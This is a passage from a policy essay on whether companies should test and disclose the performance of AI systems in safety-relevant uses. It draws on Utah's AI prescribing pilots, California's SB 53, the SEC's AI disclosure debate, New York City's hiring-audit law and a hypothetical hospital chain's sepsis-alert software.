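| 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
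| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |

A perfect record over the first 100 patients would leave a good deal of doubt, because an AI that gets one case in 100 wrong has better than a one-in-three chance of making no mistakes in 100 cases. After 500 cases without a mistake, an error rate that high is very unlikely. This may be enough evidence for an acne cream, because most mistakes would cause some irritation or waste a month of the patient's time.

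It is harder to measure how well the AI treats rare kinds of patients. Suppose one patient in 50 is pregnant and should not use one of the treatments. The first 100 patients would include about two pregnant patients, with a 13 percent chance of including none. Even 500 patients would include only about ten. If the AI handled all ten correctly, its error rate for pregnant patients could still be as high as 26 percent. The company could learn much more by testing the AI on 500 invented cases involving pregnancy before the AI treated anyone.

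The first stage also protects patients better than the second, because a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, the physician may discover the error too late to stop it. If the AI errs in one case in 100, about four of the 400 patients in the second stage would receive the wrong treatment.

As Becker's described the stages, supervision loosens after the 100th patient and again after the 500th, with no stated number of errors that would delay either step. The physicians or the state could presumably intervene if they saw a serious problem, but they would have to decide how many errors were too many after seeing the errors.

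The state could easily write a rule based on results, letting the company move to the second stage only if the physician found no more than one error in the first 100 cases. An AI that errs in 5 percent of cases would pass this test less than 4 percent of the time, while one that errs in 0.5 percent would pass 91 percent of the time. If the AI failed, the company could fix it and test it again.

Utah's earlier pilot also uses counts to set the level of review. AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, and according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, reviewers check a sample of about 10 percent. Restarting the count for each class is a good idea because an AI that handles blood pressure tablets well may do badly with antidepressants.

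In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state describes its pilots as a way to gather evidence over 12 months before it makes permanent changes to the law. It says an agreement "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of a company's technology (Utah Department of Commerce), but a patient who hears that the state has allowed an AI to prescribe could easily assume the state has endorsed it.

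### Truthful statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models (Mayer Brown, 2025). Catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also tell the truth about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

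When large developers release a new model, California law requires them to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not set a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. Each developer writes its own framework and reports on how it applied that framework.

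Under SB 53, a company that gets something wrong has a defense if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. METR's view that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how fast its research was accelerating would therefore not be enough to show a violation. However, unlike securities law, SB 53 does not require anyone to show that the statement mattered to an investor.

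Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The new maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Some redactions are necessary, since a detailed account of how a model could help someone build a weapon would itself be dangerous. But redactions also make it harder for readers to notice misleading statements.

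SB 53 would not help the patients in the hypothetical hospital, because a model that gives bad medical advice to one person at a time could injure thousands without causing any single incident large enough to count under the law.

### Comparing the rules

A rule can require someone to test a system, achieve a particular result, or publish what the test found. Only the EU AI Act requires all three, and it does not specify how accurate a system must be.

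| Rule | Does it require a test? | Does it require a result? | Does it require publication? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK reserved terms | Yes, to use the terms | Yes, safety comparable to a careful human driver | No performance figures | Starts January 2027 |
| California's order on Tesla | No | No | No | Tesla complied but sued |
| Federal agencies (M-25-21) | Yes, for high-impact AI | No | A list of uses and waivers | In force |
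| Bank guidance | Recommended | No | No | Weakened in April 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by the provider | "Appropriate" accuracy | Accuracy in the instructions | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| US model cards | No | No | To hospital users only | In force, with removal proposed |
| Utah acne pilot | Yes, physician review | None reported | None reported | Under way |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, under the developer's own framework | No | Yes, with redactions | In force |

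Only the British rule clearly ties a claim to a passing result. Cars are well suited to this because regulators can compare automated driving with human driving. A national standard for sepsis alerts would be harder to write. A hospital with a pharmacist ready to act on each alert can tolerate more false alarms than one with a single nurse on the ward, so one passing score would be too strict for some hospitals and too lenient for others.

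A rule that requires publication avoids this problem because each hospital can apply its own threshold to the vendor's figures. But if the rule does not also require testing, a vendor can comply by accurately stating that nobody has tested the product. That statement would still help a careful buyer, but not a patient whose hospital never read it.

The federal memo has the opposite weakness because it requires agencies to test some AI before use but not to publish the results. If a Veterans Affairs hospital and the rural hospital bought the same sepsis alerts, only the VA hospital would have to test them. The rural hospital could look up the software in the federal inventory and still not learn how many cases the alerts missed.

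## Should companies have to disclose how their AI was tested?

The official US proposal closest to requiring disclosure of AI testing came from the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, a panel Congress created to advise the agency. Under the proposal, companies would tell investors where they use AI, but not whether anyone has checked that it works there.

### The advisory committee's proposal

On December 4, 2025, the committee recommended that the SEC require issuers to do three things, according to the draft that *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) reproduced:

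- define what they mean by "Artificial Intelligence"
- disclose how the board oversees the deployment of AI, if it does
- report separately on how they are deploying AI and, if material, how this affects their internal operations and consumer-facing matters

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee considered existing AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent." According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it cited a source that found that only 40 percent of S&P 500 companies made AI-related disclosures and 15 percent disclosed information about board oversight of AI. The committee wanted to fit the new disclosures into Regulation S-K, the SEC's main list of what companies must report outside their financial statements, and to give companies up to a year to prepare.

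The imaginary hospital chain could follow all of this without revealing anything about testing. It could define AI as software that learns from data, say that the board's audit committee oversees it, and report that sepsis alerts now run in all 12 hospitals and have changed how nurses spend their time. An investor would not learn whether the alerts catch 60 percent of sepsis cases or 30 percent, or whether the chain knows. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) criticized the committee for leaving out the risks of deployment. Adding those risks would help a little, but a company can warn that its software may make mistakes without checking how often it does.

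Fourteen members voted for the recommendation, three of them by proxy, while two voted against and two abstained, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*. Shibolet's *SEC IAC Approves AI Disclosure Recommendations* reports that the opponents cited the extra procedural burden and the SEC's stated aim of reducing disclosure.

### How the commissioners replied

Three commissioners commented on the proposal that day, and none endorsed it. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said that investors could rely on the existing "principles-based" rules, which require companies to disclose whatever is material rather than follow a checklist. He urged the agency to resist writing prescriptive requirements "for every 'new thing' that affects a business" (Atkins, 2025, *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*).

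Hester Peirce asked why uneven disclosure was a problem, since a company with a handful of employees uses AI differently from a global one. In *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*, Peirce (2025) also worried that companies would set up a "superfluous" AI oversight function just to have something to report. She pointed out that the committee limited only its last request to material information, and argued that the SEC cannot demand immaterial disclosures unless Congress tells it to.

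Mark Uyeda was more sympathetic. He called the decision to build on existing disclosure items pragmatic and accepted that investors may need more information as AI spreads. But in *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda for Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, he warned against using securities law as "a backdoor attempt to regulate AI." He also thought companies might struggle to separate the effects of AI from the rest of their business.

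Uyeda's practical point partly supports testing. The chain cannot tell investors what its alerts contributed unless someone has compared patients with and without them, or at least counted the cases that nurses would have missed. Peirce's point about materiality is harder to answer, because if the alerts are a tiny part of the chain's costs, their failure could kill patients without mattering to a reasonable investor.

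The SEC has since moved further toward shorter disclosures. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), Atkins compared the growth of the SEC's requirements to a gym locker turning into an AI data center. In November 2026, the agency proposed cutting what companies report about executive pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). This commission seems unlikely to require companies to publish AI test results.

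### What SEC staff already look for

The SEC staff's June 2024 advice on AI, given in *The State of Disclosure Review* (Gerding, 2024), came closer to the subject of evidence because it covered whether companies have a reasonable basis for their claims. The advice was also for companies to define AI, describe their own uses instead of "generic buzz," and tailor their account of the risks. Erik Gerding, who wrote it, then ran the SEC division that reviews company filings. The division had reviewed the annual reports of about 3,300 companies in the previous fiscal year, so many companies could expect such questions.

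The advice to have a reasonable basis for claims about AI applies only when a company makes such claims, so it does not cover a hospital chain that never mentions how well its alerts work.

Questions from SEC staff can lead a company to disclose less. *SEC Comment Letter Trend*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, quotes a letter in which the staff asked why a company considered its early-stage AI programs material enough to include. A company could reasonably respond by deleting any mention of the programs.

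### A draft disclosure

In a validated-performance disclosure, a company publishes what testing showed about a system in its actual use, or states that nobody tested it. The imaginary chain might publish the following disclosure after running its sepsis alerts silently for six months. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Item | The chain's statement |
|---|---|
| Use | Warns ward nurses of possible sepsis in adults outside intensive care |
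| Version | 4.2, with an alert at a score of 15 or higher |
| Test population | 20,000 consecutive stays at all 12 hospitals, 800 of them with sepsis |
| Cases caught | 480 of 800, or 60 percent (57 to 63) |
| Correct alerts | 480 of 2,400, or 20 percent (18 to 22) |
| Weakest site | 12 of 40 cases caught, or 30 percent (18 to 45); alerts are off there |
| Comparison | Staff alone recognized 560 of the 800 cases in time; the software caught 120 of the other 240 |
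| Who tested | Our own quality team, without the vendor |
| Date | Silent trial, January to June 2026; alerts on since September 2026 |
| Monitoring | Every quarter, we review all sepsis cases, including those without an alert |
| Not tested | Whether patients do better with the alerts |

The comparison is the most useful line for a hospital considering the same software. The software flagged 2,400 patients and caught 120 whom the staff would have missed, so nurses would check 20 patients for each one they would otherwise have treated late. The rural hospital, which would accept up to 20 unnecessary checks for one earlier treatment, might narrowly decide to buy it. It would also know from the line about the weakest site to look at its laboratory first.

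A hospital chain that had not tested its alerts would write a much shorter disclosure: "We use sepsis-alert software in 12 hospitals and have not tested it on our patients." This would take no work to produce, and the executives would be uncomfortable reading it to investors at the March presentation.

### The argument for requiring it

The case for making companies publish such statements about safety-relevant uses of AI rests on five premises:

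1. Markets reward companies for deploying AI whether or not anyone tested it.
2. Existing law punishes falsehood more than missing evidence.
3. Companies can measure fitness for use, and report it comparably, at a tolerable cost.
4. Having to disclose results changes what companies do.
5. Disclosure to investors is a suitable tool for reducing harm to patients, passengers and workers.

Someone who rejects the premise about investors could still want the same statement, but would have a health or transport regulator collect it.

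### What markets reward

In the testing model, the chain earned $7 million for announcing its alerts, whether or not they worked. Suppose investors instead pay the $7 million only if the chain publishes a validation showing that the software is fit. The other assumptions stay the same: a 70 percent chance that the software is fit, a $5 million gain if it is, a $10 million loss if it isn't, and a $1 million test.

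| | Reward for any deployment | Reward only for published validation |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | $7.4 million | $7.4 million |
| Deploy untested | $7.5 million | $0.5 million |

In the notation of that model, testing now pays if:

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

The reward *s* now encourages the test instead of discouraging it. Even if patients bore $7 million of the $10 million loss, testing would still come out ahead, $7.4 million to $2.6 million.

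Investors need not ignore untested deployments completely. If they pay a share *f* of the reward for one, testing still wins as long as:

*fs* < *ps* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

With a $7 million reward, the chain will test if *f* is below about 99 percent, because it was already nearly indifferent. With a $20 million reward, *f* must be below 80 percent. The more excited investors are about AI, the more skeptical they must be of untested systems for the chain to test.

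A skeptic can reply that the evidence for this premise is weak, since share prices may rise after AI announcements for good reasons. If investors do reward AI indiscriminately, they might not read a table of detection rates. Even if they did, they might not care, because a missed case of sepsis harms the patient far more than it harms the chain.

Companies seldom publish whether they tested their AI systems, so investors cannot tell tested systems from untested ones, and the reward cannot currently depend on testing. The rerun model assumes that it would if companies disclosed this information, but does not prove it. This assumption is most believable where bad AI quickly leads to lost customers or lawsuits, and least believable where the people it harms never find out.

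### Falsehood and missing evidence

Under both securities and advertising law, the chain runs less risk by saying nothing about its alerts than by publishing a detection rate that turns out to be wrong, so it has a reason not to measure the rate.

Defenders of the existing rules can argue that the law already covers careless deployment, so a disclosure duty would just add paperwork. The FTC treated Rite Aid's untested facial recognition as an unfair practice, injured patients can sue for malpractice, and CVS must answer claims that it left AI out when explaining its profits.

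But each of those cases required an injury or a misleading statement. The rural hospital that turns on alerts without checking them has produced neither, at least until a patient dies and the family learns why. The premise is the best supported of the five.

A disclosure duty that applied only to companies that had tested their AI would punish them for testing, so lawmakers should require untested companies to publish something too, even if it is one sentence. Lawmakers could also protect a company from suits over a result that it measured in good faith and reported in full, as long as it had not hidden a worse one. The safe harbor for forecasts offers somewhat similar protection.

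### Comparable results at a tolerable cost

Two hospitals can correctly test the same software and publish very different numbers, because they may define sepsis or count alerts differently. A table that looks standardized could therefore mislead readers more than a vague sentence, because readers would trust it.

Chance adds to the problem at small hospitals. Suppose two hospitals use software that truly catches 60 percent of cases, and each has 70 cases a year. Their published rates would still differ by ten percentage points or more about one time in four, and any newspaper ranking of the two would reflect only chance.

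Professional bodies could agree on one definition for each common use, such as sepsis alerts or chest X-ray readers, and companies could publish confidence intervals with every figure. The figures still wouldn't be perfectly comparable, but buyers now often have only a vendor's brochure, so even rough figures published with their methods would be an improvement.

The amount of work depends on how many systems the rule covers. Stanford's audits took about 58 hours per model. If a hospital uses AI in nine ways and three are safety-relevant, auditing those three would take about 174 hours, or a month's work for one person. A large chain could easily manage that. A 20-bed hospital might have to write "not tested," which would be accurate but embarrassing, or share a test with similar hospitals.

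General-purpose assistants are the hardest case for this premise. The company would have to disclose which uses it tested and what it does to prevent untested uses that could affect safety.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a direct test of whether having to publish AI test results changes what companies do. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor check the software every year for differences by race and sex. Employers must post the results and tell applicants about the software.

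The audits report impact ratios. If software advances 50 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further. The city requires employers to publish the ratios but does not set a minimum.

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the students and the researchers found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices from 13. Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

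Nobody can say how many of the others broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its own hiring. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, weighs the score more than any other factor, or lets the score overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would have to publish. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such software for jobs in the city, so the law changed conduct in at least that case.

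The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that posts a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone suing it for discrimination, while the city's penalty for not posting is at most $547,500 a year. *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may advise clients to take the penalty.

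Enforcement did little to change this. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), state auditors reported in December 2025 that they had found 17 potential violations among the 32 companies they checked, while the city agency had found one. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A notice from the state comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing.

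Much of this failure comes from how the city wrote its law. If every employer above a certain size had to file a statement in one public database, even just to say that it does not use such software, an official could quickly find the employers that had not filed, and a false statement would be a separate offense. The draft disclosure has a "not tested" option for the same reason.

### Restaurants and surgeons

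Restaurant grades used to be the standard example of disclosure that works. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the requirement had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent.

A letter grade in the window is about as simple and visible as disclosure can be. But in 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that the best-known evidence that such grades prevented illness did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterward anyway. It fell similarly in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

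In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on death rates after heart bypass surgery. A 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues compared Medicare patients in those states with patients elsewhere and found that the report cards led hospitals and doctors to avoid sicker patients. Some patients also ended up at hospitals that suited them better, but overall, care cost more and patients did worse, especially the sickest.

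Published death rates can tempt surgeons to refuse very ill patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients and two die, a rate of 2 percent. Ten very ill patients then ask for surgery. If the surgeon operates, three of them will die and the published rate will rise to 4.5 percent. Six will die if the surgeon refuses, but those deaths won't count toward the rate. The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but doctors could see signs of risk that the adjustment missed.

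A hospital could similarly improve its published detection rate by declaring that its sepsis software is not for patients with late blood results. This may be the right decision if the alerts don't work for those patients, because switching them off may harm nobody, whereas refusing surgery harms a patient whom the operation would have helped. But the hospital might leave the alerts on and only drop those patients from the count, so the statement has to describe the patients the software is actually used on.

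In a better precedent, AI companies reduced the differences in their systems' error rates between groups after an independent audit made those differences public (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). The companies could retrain a model within months, and journalists and customers were paying attention. Together, these examples suggest that disclosure changes conduct when someone who matters to the company reads the results and the company can improve them more easily than it can hide or distort them.

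### Are investors the right audience?

Allmendinger and colleagues also examined how well investor filings cover harm from AI. They used AI models to classify 1,901 incidents by type of risk, each involving a company that had filed with the SEC both before and after the incident. In half the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk in either set of filings.

Filings mentioned the relevant type of risk in 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies that only deployed someone else's AI, such as a hospital chain that buys its alerts, had warned of the risk beforehand in 24 percent of incidents, compared with 58 percent for companies that supplied the AI.

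The share of incidents with no relevant disclosure in company filings fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But a company counts as having disclosed a risk if it mentions the right kind of harm, even if it hasn't measured anything.

This pattern is roughly what we would expect from Peirce's reasoning. If companies must disclose only what matters to investors, they will leave out harm that costs the company little. She and her colleagues might call this a sensible division of labor, in which the SEC protects investors and health regulators protect patients.

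Mining is the best counterexample. In 2010, Congress ordered mine owners that file with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not file, and estimated that injuries fell by 13 percent, even though the same records were already public elsewhere. Managers apparently behaved differently once the records appeared in reports to investors. Congress also instructed the SEC directly, so Peirce's objection about the agency's authority does not apply here.

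However, mine inspectors had already recorded the violations and accidents, so mine owners only had to copy them into another document. Nobody keeps an official count of the sepsis cases that software missed. A disclosure rule for AI would have to get the evidence collected before investors could react to it.

The rule would also miss most of the relevant organizations. Of the 9,001 AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which was not in their sample of registrants, had more incidents than any registrant except Alphabet. Their counts rely on press coverage, which favors famous companies, but the gap is too large for that bias to explain. Nonprofit hospitals have no shareholders and generally file no annual report with the SEC.

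For patients, the weakest part of the argument is that it makes investors the audience. A public database run by a health regulator could cover both nonprofit hospitals and publicly traded chains, and investors could read it too. SEC filings make more sense for a company whose value depends on AI, such as the alert vendor, because its investors have their own reasons to care about the detection rate.

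### Ways around the rule

The easiest way to cheat would be to run a test that almost any system can pass. Suppose the chain could replace its $1 million test with one that costs $100,000 and lets through nine out of ten unfit systems. If investors pay the same $7 million for any published pass, the weak test is worth:

0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 0.9 × (7 − 10) − 0.1 = $7.49 million

This beats the $7.4 million from the proper test. A rule that only required companies to say "we tested it" would therefore give the chain a reason to test badly. Readers need to see the test's population, definitions and number of cases so they can discount a weak test.

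A company could also run many tests and publish only the best result. If software truly catches half of sepsis cases, and ten hospitals each test it on 70 cases, the best result will average about 59 percent. Requiring companies to register each test before running it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, would make the other nine results harder to hide.

Disclosures can also become boilerplate over time. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that companies' cybersecurity warnings once helped to predict breaches. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include such warnings whatever their actual exposure, and the warnings became less predictive. AI warnings may also be turning into boilerplate. Among the 845 incidents where a company had disclosed the type of risk both before and after, 45 percent led to no change in the relevant passage,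 and another 44 percent led only to changes that added no information about the risk.

A table of results is harder to fill with boilerplate, because the numbers have to come from actual tests. But "not tested" could itself become boilerplate. If most hospitals write it, none will be embarrassed to, and patients will get used to it as they have to other warnings.

Vendors will object that test results are trade secrets, but the draft disclosure contains no code or training data, and a rival cannot copy software from its detection rate. Some details deserve protection. A school that published which knives its weapons scanners miss would help attackers, so it might give those results to the regulator and publish only the overall rate. Vendors' contracts may also forbid customers to publish performance figures, and lawmakers would have to make such clauses unenforceable for the rule to work.

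### Other ways to get AI tested

Disclosure is an indirect way to protect patients, because somebody has to read the results and act on them. The main alternatives put pressure on companies at different times.

| Approach | When it applies | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Before use | Can keep an unfit system off the wards | One standard for very different hospitals |
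| Liability | After an injury | Compensates victims | Patients seldom learn that software failed them |
| Purchasing conditions | Before payment | Each buyer sets its own threshold | Small buyers have little bargaining power |
| Independent audit | Before or during use | Checks the company's own figures | The company usually chooses and pays the auditor |
| Directors' duty of oversight | After a failure | Gives the board a reason to ask questions | Shareholders must show bad faith |

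Government approval suits self-driving cars better than sepsis alerts, whose value depends on the hospital using them. Approval also makes patients wait longer for software that works.

Liability gives a company a reason to test without prescribing a method. In the testing model, a chain that earns no reward for its announcement will test if it expects to pay more than about a third of the $10 million loss. If it earns $7 million for any deployment, tested or not, even expecting to pay the full $10 million would not quite be enough to make it test. Liability would be more effective if investors stopped rewarding untested systems.

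In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, Tim O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that companies report serious AI failures instead of test results. They want the SEC to draw on its 2023 cybersecurity rule to define material AI incidents, such as systematic model failures and errors that require widespread customer remediation. Reporting failures would cost less than testing everything, and companies would find it harder to make the results look better than they are. But a company can report only the failures it notices, so the hospitals that monitor least would report the fewest incidents.

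A large buyer can get most of the benefit of disclosure by contract. The chain could agree to pay for the alerts only after a silent trial on its own wards shows that they catch at least half of all cases. Rural hospitals could buy as a group on the same terms. These contracts require no new law, and they produce evidence from the wards where the alerts would be used. They don't help hospitals that don't ask for a trial, or patients who want to know which hospitals asked for one.

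Independent audits work best alongside one of the other approaches. An auditor could confirm that the chain included all 20,000 stays in its test, which readers of the table cannot check. New York's experience suggests that the auditor should file the report directly with the regulator, so that the client cannot withhold an unfavorable one.

Corporate law also gives directors some responsibility for finding out what their company's AI does. In a 1996 case about the health care company Caremark, a court in Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, said that directors could be liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about wrongdoing. They can also be liable for consciously ignoring such a system's warnings. Shareholders rarely win these cases, because poor judgment is not enough. But in 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against directors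 of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for food safety.

Patient safety is as central to a hospital chain as food safety is to an ice cream maker, so a board that had no way of hearing about failures in software that guides patients' care might face a similar claim. No Delaware court had issued a final decision applying this duty to AI when lawyers at the firm Akerman discussed it in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. A board could also easily satisfy the duty on paper by receiving a quarterly report on AI, even if the report contained no detection rates. If the chain had to publish "not tested" beside its sepsis alerts every year, its directors would find it much harder to argue that they hadn't been warned.
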